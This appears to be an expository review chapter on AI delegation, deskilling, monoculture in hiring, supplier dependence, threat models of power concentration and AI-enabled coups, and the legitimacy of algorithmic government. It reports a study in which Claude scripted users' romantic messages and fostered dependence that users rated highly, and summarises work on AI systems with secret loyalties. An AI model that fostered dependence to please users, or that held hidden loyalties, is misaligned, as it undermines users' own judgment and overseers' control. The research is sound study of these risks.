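People also hand over decisions that no employer or school supervises. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define AI delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less thought than the person would otherwise have given it. A woman who asks a chatbot how fixed-rate mortgages work is looking for information. If she then takes the mortgage it suggests without looking at another, she has delegated the choice.

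Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that nobody knows how common this is. Most studies ask people whether they use AI for advice, or would, but do not observe what they do with the advice. They add that there is almost no research on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to think for themselves.

Some of the closest evidence on actual behaviour comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three risks at that level. Moderate or severe potential for any of the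 three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude told them the exact words and emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the message. Some users later regretted sending these messages, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to please users may encourage this kind of dependence.

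Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that the exchange had led someone to act against their own values. They think this is probably an underestimate, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report regret. But classifier errors could also inflate such a low figure. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 5,000 would be enough to produce about that many cases. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a man who asked for 50 messages had become worse at writing his own, or had always found it hard and was glad of the help.

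### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Most people cannot navigate by the stars and do not need to. Sharma and colleagues use this example to argue that deskilling disempowers people only when they need the lost skill to understand the world, judge what matters to them or act on that judgment. Kai Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that doing an obsolete task can still teach something valuable. A doctor can let a computer calculate a risk score, but she still needs to notice when the result makes no sense for her patient. If she learned to do that by calculating scores herself, doctors who leave the calculations to a computer will have to learn it another way.

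By this reasoning, the benefits office can let its staff forget how to work out a payment by hand, since a second program can check the sum. It should be more careful to preserve their ability to tell a forged letter from a badly written one, at least while it relies on them to catch the system's mistakes. If the system were so accurate that human review only made its decisions worse, that argument would be much weaker. Yao replies that even with a flawless system, people would still have to decide what it should aim at and whether to challenge its results, and that they need practice at this too.

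New skills may also replace old ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing AI agents. These are developers' own accounts, and a developer who can now produce a type of program with AI may not be able to tell whether it is any good. People who cannot afford a lawyer or get a doctor's appointment might get no advice without AI, in which case there is little skill to lose.

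People can also learn from a machine's advice, depending on how they use it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four engineers who only asked for finished code scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than the four who asked for code. In Liu's second trial, participants who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, while those who asked for answers did worse.

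People in both trials chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons may reflect existing differences between them rather than the effects of how they used it. Liu's participants who reported not using the AI got 89% right, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had any help. The school trial gives better evidence because it included a version of the chatbot designed to guide pupils. Liu and colleagues report that this version partly prevented the harm.

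### Evidence over years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, too short to show how skills change over a 40-year career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies have records of millions of users, but these show only what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. According to the paper, nobody can currently tell whether AI is already eroding skills at scale.

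Some researchers have used existing records to study longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of interactions with a commercial learning platover the 11 quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. Song Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online practice with their entry to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with AI helping programmers who use it alongside practice and holding back those who use it in place of practice. Neither study assigned AI at random, so other differences between people or periods may explain part of the results.

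There is less evidence about professionals. Natali and colleagues' systematic review found 22 papers on deskilling in medicine, mostly interviews, reviews and opinion pieces rather than tests of what doctors could do. None of the studies above followed caseworkers, judges or others who make decisions for the state. Researchers also do not know how quickly a lost skill returns, or whether trainees who start with AI ever catch up with those who start without it.

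A large agency could answer some of these questions itself. It could introduce a new tool in half its offices, chosen at random, and every six months test staff in all its offices on files they must decide without the tool's advice. After two years it could switch the tool off for a month in a few offices and see how quickly staff regained any lost skill. It would have to plan this before the tool reached every office, because afterwards there would be no offices without the tool for comparison.

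## How control concentrates in fewer hands

Delegating decisions to algorithms can concentrate control in four ways. An agency whose staff have lost the skill to do a job depends on whoever supplies the software that does it. A single setting can replace many people's judgements. Organisations that share a model can all make the same mistakes. People in power may no longer need the cooperation of others who could refuse. The evidence for these claims varies widely, and fixing one problem can leave the others in place.

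### One setting in place of many judgements

Suppose the imaginary benefits office has 200 caseworkers, and a minister wants them to refuse more claims without a change in the law. She has to send all of them an instruction. Some will object, one may show it to a journalist, and many will apply it half-heartedly. If software decides the claims instead, an administrator can change a threshold in an afternoon, and perhaps three people will know. US immigration officials did something similar when they removed "release" from the recommendations their risk tool could make.

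Private decisions can converge in the same way. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

How far control concentrates depends on who can change the algorithm's settings. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from pymetrics, a recruitment company that shared this control with its clients. Pymetrics designed online games to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, then built models that compared applicants' play with that of at least 50 current employees in the same role. The employer chose those employees and made the final decision. But the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at people the model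 did not recommend. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so an applicant who failed at one company automatically failed at the others using the same model.

Centralisation can also make a bad setting easier to find. Under a US guideline, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues separately checked each position with enough data, about 11% of them failed the test for Black applicants. They could do this because one company held the records of 156 employers, which they would otherwise have had to get from each employer's recruiter. However, a single supplier can also refuse everyone access.

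### Shared models and shared errors

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. Suppose that ten employers each reject an applicant with probability 0.3. She can expect three rejections on average whether or not they share a model. But if they judge independently, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one model, it is 30%.

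Real employers never judge quite independently, because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose that each employer rejects the weakest 10% of applicants with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.23. The average rejection rate is still about 0.3, but roughly 3.5% of applicants are rejected by every employer, even without a shared model. Universal rejection is therefore evidence of monoculture only when it is more common than differences between applicants would explain.

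*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall, even when it is more accurate than the firms' own recruiters. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

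An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's recruiter ranks them correctly 70% of the time and puts the best candidate last the other 30%. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 10% of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value to each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 7.05 | 14.1 |
| One firm | 7.85 with the algorithm, 6.85 without | 14.7 |
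| Both firms | 7.00 | 14.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When two recruiters work separately and each overlooks the best candidate 30% of the time, both miss her only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If only one misses her, the other firm hires her. When both firms use the algorithm, they both miss her 10% of the time.

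Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better, on average, than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is an algorithm more accurate than the humans that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall. Other algorithms would still help. In the example, one that overlooked the best candidate only 5% of the time would raise the total to 14.5.

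The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves other models of monoculture open. An applicant may care more about whether the same person goes without a job every time. That would not change Kleinberg and Raghavan's total, which measures only the quality of the people hired.

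### What hiring data show

Bommasani and colleagues had records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every application had independently carried the average 41.8% chance of rejection, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also gave significantly lower figures than they observed.

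Part of the reason is that the models shared their inputs. Applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Universal rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is limited because the economists designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some would be rejected everywhere even if every employer judged alone. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the games predict good work, so nobody can tell how much of the 4% reflects shared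 error rather than shared recognition of weak applicants.

When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants who tried a plausible range of positions would need 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

Language models could spread this overlap beyond one vendor's clients. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models, each from a different developer, choose between two synthetic applicants for a job. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant. Random choices would have excluded about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave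 as they want, and 17.3% after it.

Much of this increase may be improvement. Ten perfect judges would always agree on which of two applicants to reject, so they would exclude half of all applicants. Most of the extra agreement was unrelated to race, sex or age, and the models' choices had become more closely related to applicants' skills, degrees and past jobs. The age gap is harder to defend. When the researchers varied only the name and graduation year on a profile, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Real CVs contain much more information than these profiles, so rates in actual hiring could be quite different.

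More accurate models do not necessarily fix the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that improving individual models in several kinds of commercial system did little to stop people from getting the same result from all of them.

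### Dependence on suppliers

A supplier gains power over a client that cannot inspect the product or afford to switch suppliers. Trade secrecy can prevent inspection, which may leave a benefits office unable to explain its own decisions.

Switching costs make it hard to leave a supplier. Suppose moving to a rival's system would cost the office £500,000 in data transfer and retraining, and the rival charges £200,000 a year. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier can charge nearly £300,000 a year before the office would save money by leaving. It can also refuse to make changes the office wants. The office's position is weaker still if it has dismissed its investigators, because it can't easily go back to doing the work by hand. A client's chosen supplier may also change hands, as pymetrics did when another company bought it in August 2022.

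Building software in-house does not guarantee independence either, since even the IT experts at some Dutch agencies could no longer untangle their own systems.

### The behavioural feasible set

With a language model, the client also depends on the supplier's values. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations that a client can get from a model after its supplier has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. Formally, the set contains every pattern of recommendations *p* that satisfies

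*D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) ≤ κ

where *p*₀ is the model's usual pattern, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and κ is how far the supplier's training lets the model move. When there are two options and the model usually picks one of them with probability *q*, a client can reverse that preference only if κ is at least −½ ln[4*q*(1 − *q*)]. This threshold is 0.51 for a model that picks the option 90% of the time and 1.61 for one that picks it 99% of the time.

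Clients cannot observe κ, so Park tested for it indirectly with 20 business dilemmas. In each, one option fitted AI companies' published values and the other served a legitimate business aim. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholder returns, a financial crisis and competition. Park then counted how often pressure reversed a preference for the option that fitted the companies' values.

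| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured that option under neutral wording | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models, GPT and Claude, never reversed on physical safety or honesty. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed under 78% of the pressures and Claude under 11%, so the choice of supplier affects which trade-offs a client can get help with. In a second test, Llama ranked the interests of five groups in eight business decisions. It put shareholders first in 69% of its answers before training and 28% afterwards, while the share putting customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings were about equally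 lopsided before and after, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another.

The table probably overstates the effect of training on Llama. Before training, the model picked the favoured option only 58% of the time on average in those 10 dilemmas, so a slight push could reverse its preference. Three short, simple pressures are also not enough to support Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem. Managers can ignore advice they dislike, so the supplier limits what the organisation decides only to the extent that staff follow the model, although the evidence on automation bias suggests that they often will.

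Some of this rigidity protects people outside the firm, such as the families who buy the food, because the model does not change its advice when the firm pleads bankruptcy. But both the families and the client should worry that one supplier settles such questions for many organisations at once, without explaining how, and can change its answers in the next update.

### The power to refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants refused to work for them, the central bank would not give them money, and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within days. An automated payment system that accepted commands from anyone with the password would have released the money without any official's agreement.

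Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers, so their leaders have a reason to look after people even when no law requires it. If AI systems can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each organisation has a good reason to replace people, and those that don't will fall behind competitors. People then have less bargaining power. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, loses little when citizens go on strike, and those companies can use their wealth to lobby for laws that speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

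Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned about deliberate seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they describe how a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, or a small group could keep the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design to itself. Their remedies include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. A system that refuses would restore some of the protection that Kapp's civil servants provided. It would also need the kind of rigidity that Park measured, and it would fail if the plotters controlled its training.

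Chan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that power could shift away from people altogether or concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite". This group consists of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these roles. Chan and colleagues stress that neither outcome is inevitable, because people would have to hand over the power. But each group might think its own contribution to the risk too small to worry about. Members of the coding elite also have very unequal power. An employed programmer can refuse to build something, but her refusal matters less if an AI system can write the code instead.

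In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a shift is near. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations keep control of it. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power.

People can also have political influence without being economically useful. Most pensioners do no paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that an election binds a government only as long as officials and soldiers enforce the result.

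Oil offers a partial historical test because it gives a government money it does not have to raise from taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Even an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, so both results are weak evidence about a state that could do without them.

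Many AI experts nonetheless take the danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds in late 2025. Those who rated "power centralization" gave it an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030 at 18% (95% confidence interval: 12.1% to 24.8%) if current practices continue, and at 11% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns. These figures are opinions about a very broad category, which includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

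### Open models, competition and human officials

Open models, which anyone can download and run, reduce dependence on suppliers. An organisation that runs its own copy does not have to accept the developer's next update, and with enough expertise it can change the model's priorities through further training. But the ten models in Bone's study, all open and from different developers, agreed far more often than chance would predict, so an organisation that runs its own model can still make the same mistakes as others.

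Competition has similar limits. It can keep prices down and give clients alternatives, but rival developers train their models on much of the same public data. Competition can also push organisations towards the same model. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's market, both firms adopt the algorithm because they compete.

AI can also spread power by making expertise cheaper for people outside institutions. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to check a benefits decision for mistakes, although the benefits office still decides whether to correct them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI can widen access to advice but warn of a "monoculture of advice" if many people act on similar answers from a few providers. Personalised systems, different ways of asking and distrust of algorithms would all weaken that effect.

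Finally, human officials often abuse the power that automation takes from them. Officials who can refuse unjust orders can also refuse just ones, and officials in the American South used this freedom for decades to keep Black citizens from registering to vote. In Kline's experiment, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names, but the gap varied widely between companies, so a Black applicant whom one employer turned away could do better at another. She would lose that chance if every employer used the same biased model, although a single correction might then remove the bias everywhere. A benefits claimant usually cannot choose her caseworker, so differences between officials are a matter of luck for her and do not give her a second chance.

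## Whether decisions made by algorithm can be legitimate

A benefits claimant can't choose her caseworker or the office's software. Both have power over her, so it matters whether that power is legitimate. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions over people, and an authority can be accurate without it. Suppose the office buys a system that decides 2% of claims wrongly, where its caseworkers got 5% wrong. A mother whose payment the system correctly stops has no mistake to complain about, but she can still ask why she should have to obey a program whose reasoning nobody at the office can explain to her.

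Legitimacy also differs from acceptance. People have put up with many governments that had no right to rule them, and have resented taxes imposed by a fairly elected parliament. Surveys measure acceptance, but only moral and political argument can show whether a government has a right to rule. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions have largely used the word "legitimacy" without engaging with the philosophy behind it.

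### Results, procedures or both

Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists think a procedure is legitimate because of its results, so the office should switch to the system as soon as it produces better results. Pure proceduralists reply that it is hard to know in advance which results are best, so a procedure needs virtues of its own, such as letting the people it affects understand it and have a say. Reducing errors from 5% to 2% does not give a procedure those virtues. On mixed accounts, both results and procedure count.

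Danaher prefers a mixed account because an account based only on results or only on procedure can justify something terrible. The first would let a court mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and the second would make a respectful and open process legitimate even when it clearly led to bad decisions. But under a mixed account, somebody still has to make the hard judgment of how many wrong decisions a better procedure is worth. If the office gives every claimant a hearing, for example, and the hearings raise the error rate from 2% to 3%, that means 100 more wrong decisions in 10,000 claims.

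### Estlund on rule by those who know best

The American philosopher David Estlund studied an awkward consequence of judging governments by their results, which is that it seems to favour epistocracy. In Danaher's version, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge the legitimacy of public procedures by these outcomes.
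2. In any society, some people know better than the rest what these outcomes are.
3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

Estlund argues that knowing more than other people does not give someone authority over them, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to padlock his fridge. Estlund thinks that anyone who wants to coerce people needs a justification that those people can understand and could not reasonably reject. Experts may be unable to give one, because they often know more than they can put into words, or can explain it only to other experts.

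Estlund had in mind a stable group of people who are generally wiser than the rest. Danaher follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in using a broader definition that includes groups who know best about only one kind of decision, and only for a while. This makes the argument easier to extend to software, because an office that hands decisions to a model because it predicts better is also basing authority on apparently superior knowledge.

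### Danaher's argument

Danaher's own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He distinguishes this problem, opacity, from the secret collection of personal data. An office could get every claimant's consent to use her tax records and then feed the records into a model that nobody can understand.

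Danaher thinks the first premise requires people to understand more than that a system picks those most likely to be evading tax. If the state is to treat them as equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though not every detail of its code. Many human institutions fail this demanding standard. Few citizens, for example, could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts to explain such decisions, but considers this a compromise we should move beyond if we can.

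Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, proposes a weaker premise, that a decision is prima facie less legitimate when people cannot understand it and take an informed part in it. A government that wants to use an opaque system would then have to justify it, and good enough reasons could outweigh this objection. This premise is easier to defend because it does not imply that every central bank is illegitimate.

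To illustrate the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know why the company does this, but they cannot find anything unless the software plans their route. He fears that public decisions will go the same way, moving from systems people can follow to ones they cannot. Designers could in principle build more understandable systems, but he sees three obstacles. Companies and agencies have an interest in secrecy, machine learning produces rules that are hard to interpret, and new programs run on top of old ones until understanding the whole would take enormous effort.

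The three obstacles are real, but they do not affect every system. A claimant can read a points system that fits on a sheet of paper, and she may understand it better than she understood her caseworker's hunches. The officials who gave Dutch women smaller grants because they could sew were also applying a rule applicants could not have guessed.

People may understand a system and still have no say in it. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* extends the philosopher Cristina Lafont's criticism of political "shortcuts", which bypass citizens when they should be helping to make the decisions that govern them. An office could publish every weight in its scoring system without asking anyone outside whether it should look for underpayments too. Making the system easier to interpret would not fix this lack of participation.

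One might reply that the people who design the software hold the real power. Danaher answers that this would only replace the threat of algocracy with that of epistocracy, and that even the designers cannot understand some systems.

### Resistance and four ways to adapt

The writer Evgeny Morozov wants people to resist such systems politically, and even to sabotage them. Danaher doubts that resistance could work everywhere, because data-collecting devices are now so common that people hardly notice them. He also thinks resistance would sacrifice too many benefits. Software helps understaffed tax agencies find evaders, helps electricity grids use renewable power, and might reduce officials' bias. These are good reasons not to reject algorithms altogether, but they do not rule out refusing a particular one. San Francisco, for example, barred its departments from using facial recognition in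 2019 but kept its other software.

Danaher then considers four ways to keep the benefits while letting people participate. The most familiar is human review. He argues that if nobody can interpret a system, reviewers cannot properly assess it. If specialists can interpret it, claimants and judges have to take the specialists' word for what it does, which is epistocracy again. Reviewers cannot understand an uninterpretable system, but they can sometimes catch its errors. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores because they had other information about the families. The objection about specialists is strongest when they all work for the agency or its vendor. In a trial, each side can call its own expert, though few benefits claimants could pay for one.

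In 2013, Danaher himself proposed cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or brain implants that might help ordinary people process more information and control their biases. He now thinks that modest enhancement would only bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans, who cannot follow a system with billions of components either. It could, however, reduce the gap between experts and everyone else, and it might work if the law also limited governments to systems that the cleverest humans can understand. He finds this combination the most viable option, but it depends on enhancement technology that still does not exist, and simplifying the software would be easier.

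Another suggestion is "sousveillance", in which citizens use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities. Danaher dismisses it because a recording doesn't help anyone understand a complex model. This is true of one person with a phone, but groups can learn a lot about a system from the outside. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and compared them with later arrests. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were far more likely than white people to have been rated high risk. Researchers still disagree about whether this made COMPAS unfair, but they have been able to debate the question without seeing the formula.

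Finally, each citizen could have a personal algorithmic assistant to explain the systems that affect her. Danaher raised three objections in 2016: individuals lack the huge datasets that make such tools powerful, most people could not build an assistant and would depend on those who could, and people might defer to the assistant. His evidence for the last was chess, where the best teams at the time combined a person and a computer, but strong players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the machine too much.

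Today's chatbots weaken the objection about building an assistant, since anyone with a phone can ask one to explain a decision letter or draft an appeal. A claimant still depends on the company that made the chatbot, but that company is usually not the one that sold the benefits office its system, so she gets something like a second opinion. The objection about data remains as strong as ever when the office keeps its model secret. The chatbot can explain the published rules but can only guess why the model flagged her, and its guess may sound as confident as its explanation.

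Evidence on the objection about deference is mixed. In the trials described earlier, people who asked AI for explanations or hints tended to do better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. So a claimant who wants to understand the rules may learn them, but one who pastes in the letter and sends off whatever comes back has participated only in name. Some would say the chatbot has become part of her mind, as a notebook might. Danaher replies that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and that using a calculator does not give anyone conscious understanding of the calculation.

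### The cost of understanding

People may be unable in practice to understand a system that they could understand in principle. Chomanski imagines a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any change in the law. The council formally satisfies this requirement by inviting everyone to a meeting, but holds it in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. Chomanski thinks that a government does much the same when it defends an algorithm by saying that anyone who learns enough computer science can understand it.

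Most voters will reasonably decide not to learn it. Suppose a claimant would need 40 hours of study to judge the office's model, a better model would be worth £2,000 to her, and her efforts have a one in 100,000 chance of bringing it about. Her expected benefit from studying is 2p. People who never expect to need benefits have even less reason to study the model. People the system affects have more reason, but they are often poorer and less able to spare the time, so Chomanski sees a problem of social justice as well as one of legitimacy.

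Chomanski also compares algorithms with human judges. A judge may be harsher when she is hungry (though researchers dispute the evidence for this) or when the defendant is unattractive, and she may care about her own career. Defendants cannot observe her thinking either. He concludes that governments seem to have good reasons to use algorithms, even though this makes decisions harder to understand.

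Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, goes further and denies that opacity is a problem in itself. In his view, opacity makes human government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the government's obligations. For example, a minister who hides her reasons may breach a duty to give them. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers apply to them with somewhat less force. He concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

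His argument is strongest against the idea of an algorithm overseeing a political system. In the cases described in earlier sections, a ministry or agency chose the software and used it to exercise its own power. Software may have no duty to give reasons, but the tax office that runs it does, and buying a system that makes this duty harder to fulfil doesn't remove it.

### Explaining the system to the public

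The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) explains where such a duty comes from in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He separates three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how those in power use it, and who has the right to use it. A good purpose settles only the first. Lazar argues that people would still have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator, because he rules without their authorisation. Algorithms make the question of who decides more pressing, since the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in many places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

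Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether those who govern are following the rules and have the right to govern. He imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable cannot prove that anyone appointed him, so Lazar thinks he has no authority over the passer-by, even though the town did choose him.

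Officials therefore owe explanations mainly to the political community, and not only to the person whose case they decided. A claimant whom the office rightly refuses may have no complaint about the result, but every citizen can object if the office used an unauthorised method. Officials must be able to explain any decision when asked, but they need not explain every decision in advance. Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people made the choices behind it. Officials need not explain the model's internal mathematics. In the Robodebt case, it was enough to learn that the system averaged people's incomes.

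One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would rather have a drug that works than one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well. A benefits office trying to recover money does not share the claimant's interests. But Lazar overstates the difference when he says that randomised trials could not conceivably be used for pretrial risk predictions. The Wisconsin trial of risk scores tested whether the scores changed judges' decisions and defendants' behaviour, although it could not show what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

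In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks what kind of explanation would give the public some control over these systems. One popular kind, the counterfactual, shows a person what would have changed the decision, such as more money in the bank. This helps her get what she wants, but it also gives the state more power over how she lives. Pamuk imagines parents who learn from a child-protection algorithm's explanation that they must give up alcohol or move house to get their child back. They could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to check whether the advice made sense. Complying would also make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, and so make the system harder to reform.

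Pamuk also criticises full technical transparency, because only specialists can use the information, and many of them work for private companies. She would instead require a public justification of the whole system, in terms citizens can understand and by standards they have set politically. One of her cases is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In its first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. A counterfactual explanation would identify the post that led to a student losing her visa, and others would learn from it to keep quiet. To justify the system, the State Department would have to defend revoking visas over posts, its definition of "support", and the number of mistakes.

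Lazar is more open to counterfactuals, but for a different purpose. He would change only the race in a person's file to see whether the result changed, which helps the public check for discrimination without telling anybody how to live. He and Pamuk both want explanations addressed to the public, and both proposals face the problem Chomanski raises, that few members of the public will read the explanations.

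The evidence is more encouraging when a system affects many people at once. In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England used an algorithm to set A-level grades, partly from each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Knowing that she would have got an A at a more successful school was no use to an individual student, but the public quickly understood the method's flaw, and the government dropped it within days. Benefits claimants rarely get that much attention, and a mother whose payment stops also needs to know the reason in her own case to appeal.

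### A defence of AI technocracy

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) considers an extreme case, a "magical decision box" that makes better policy than people can. He argues that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and that governments should adopt the policies that best serve those values. He concludes that governments should use AI if it is better at finding them.

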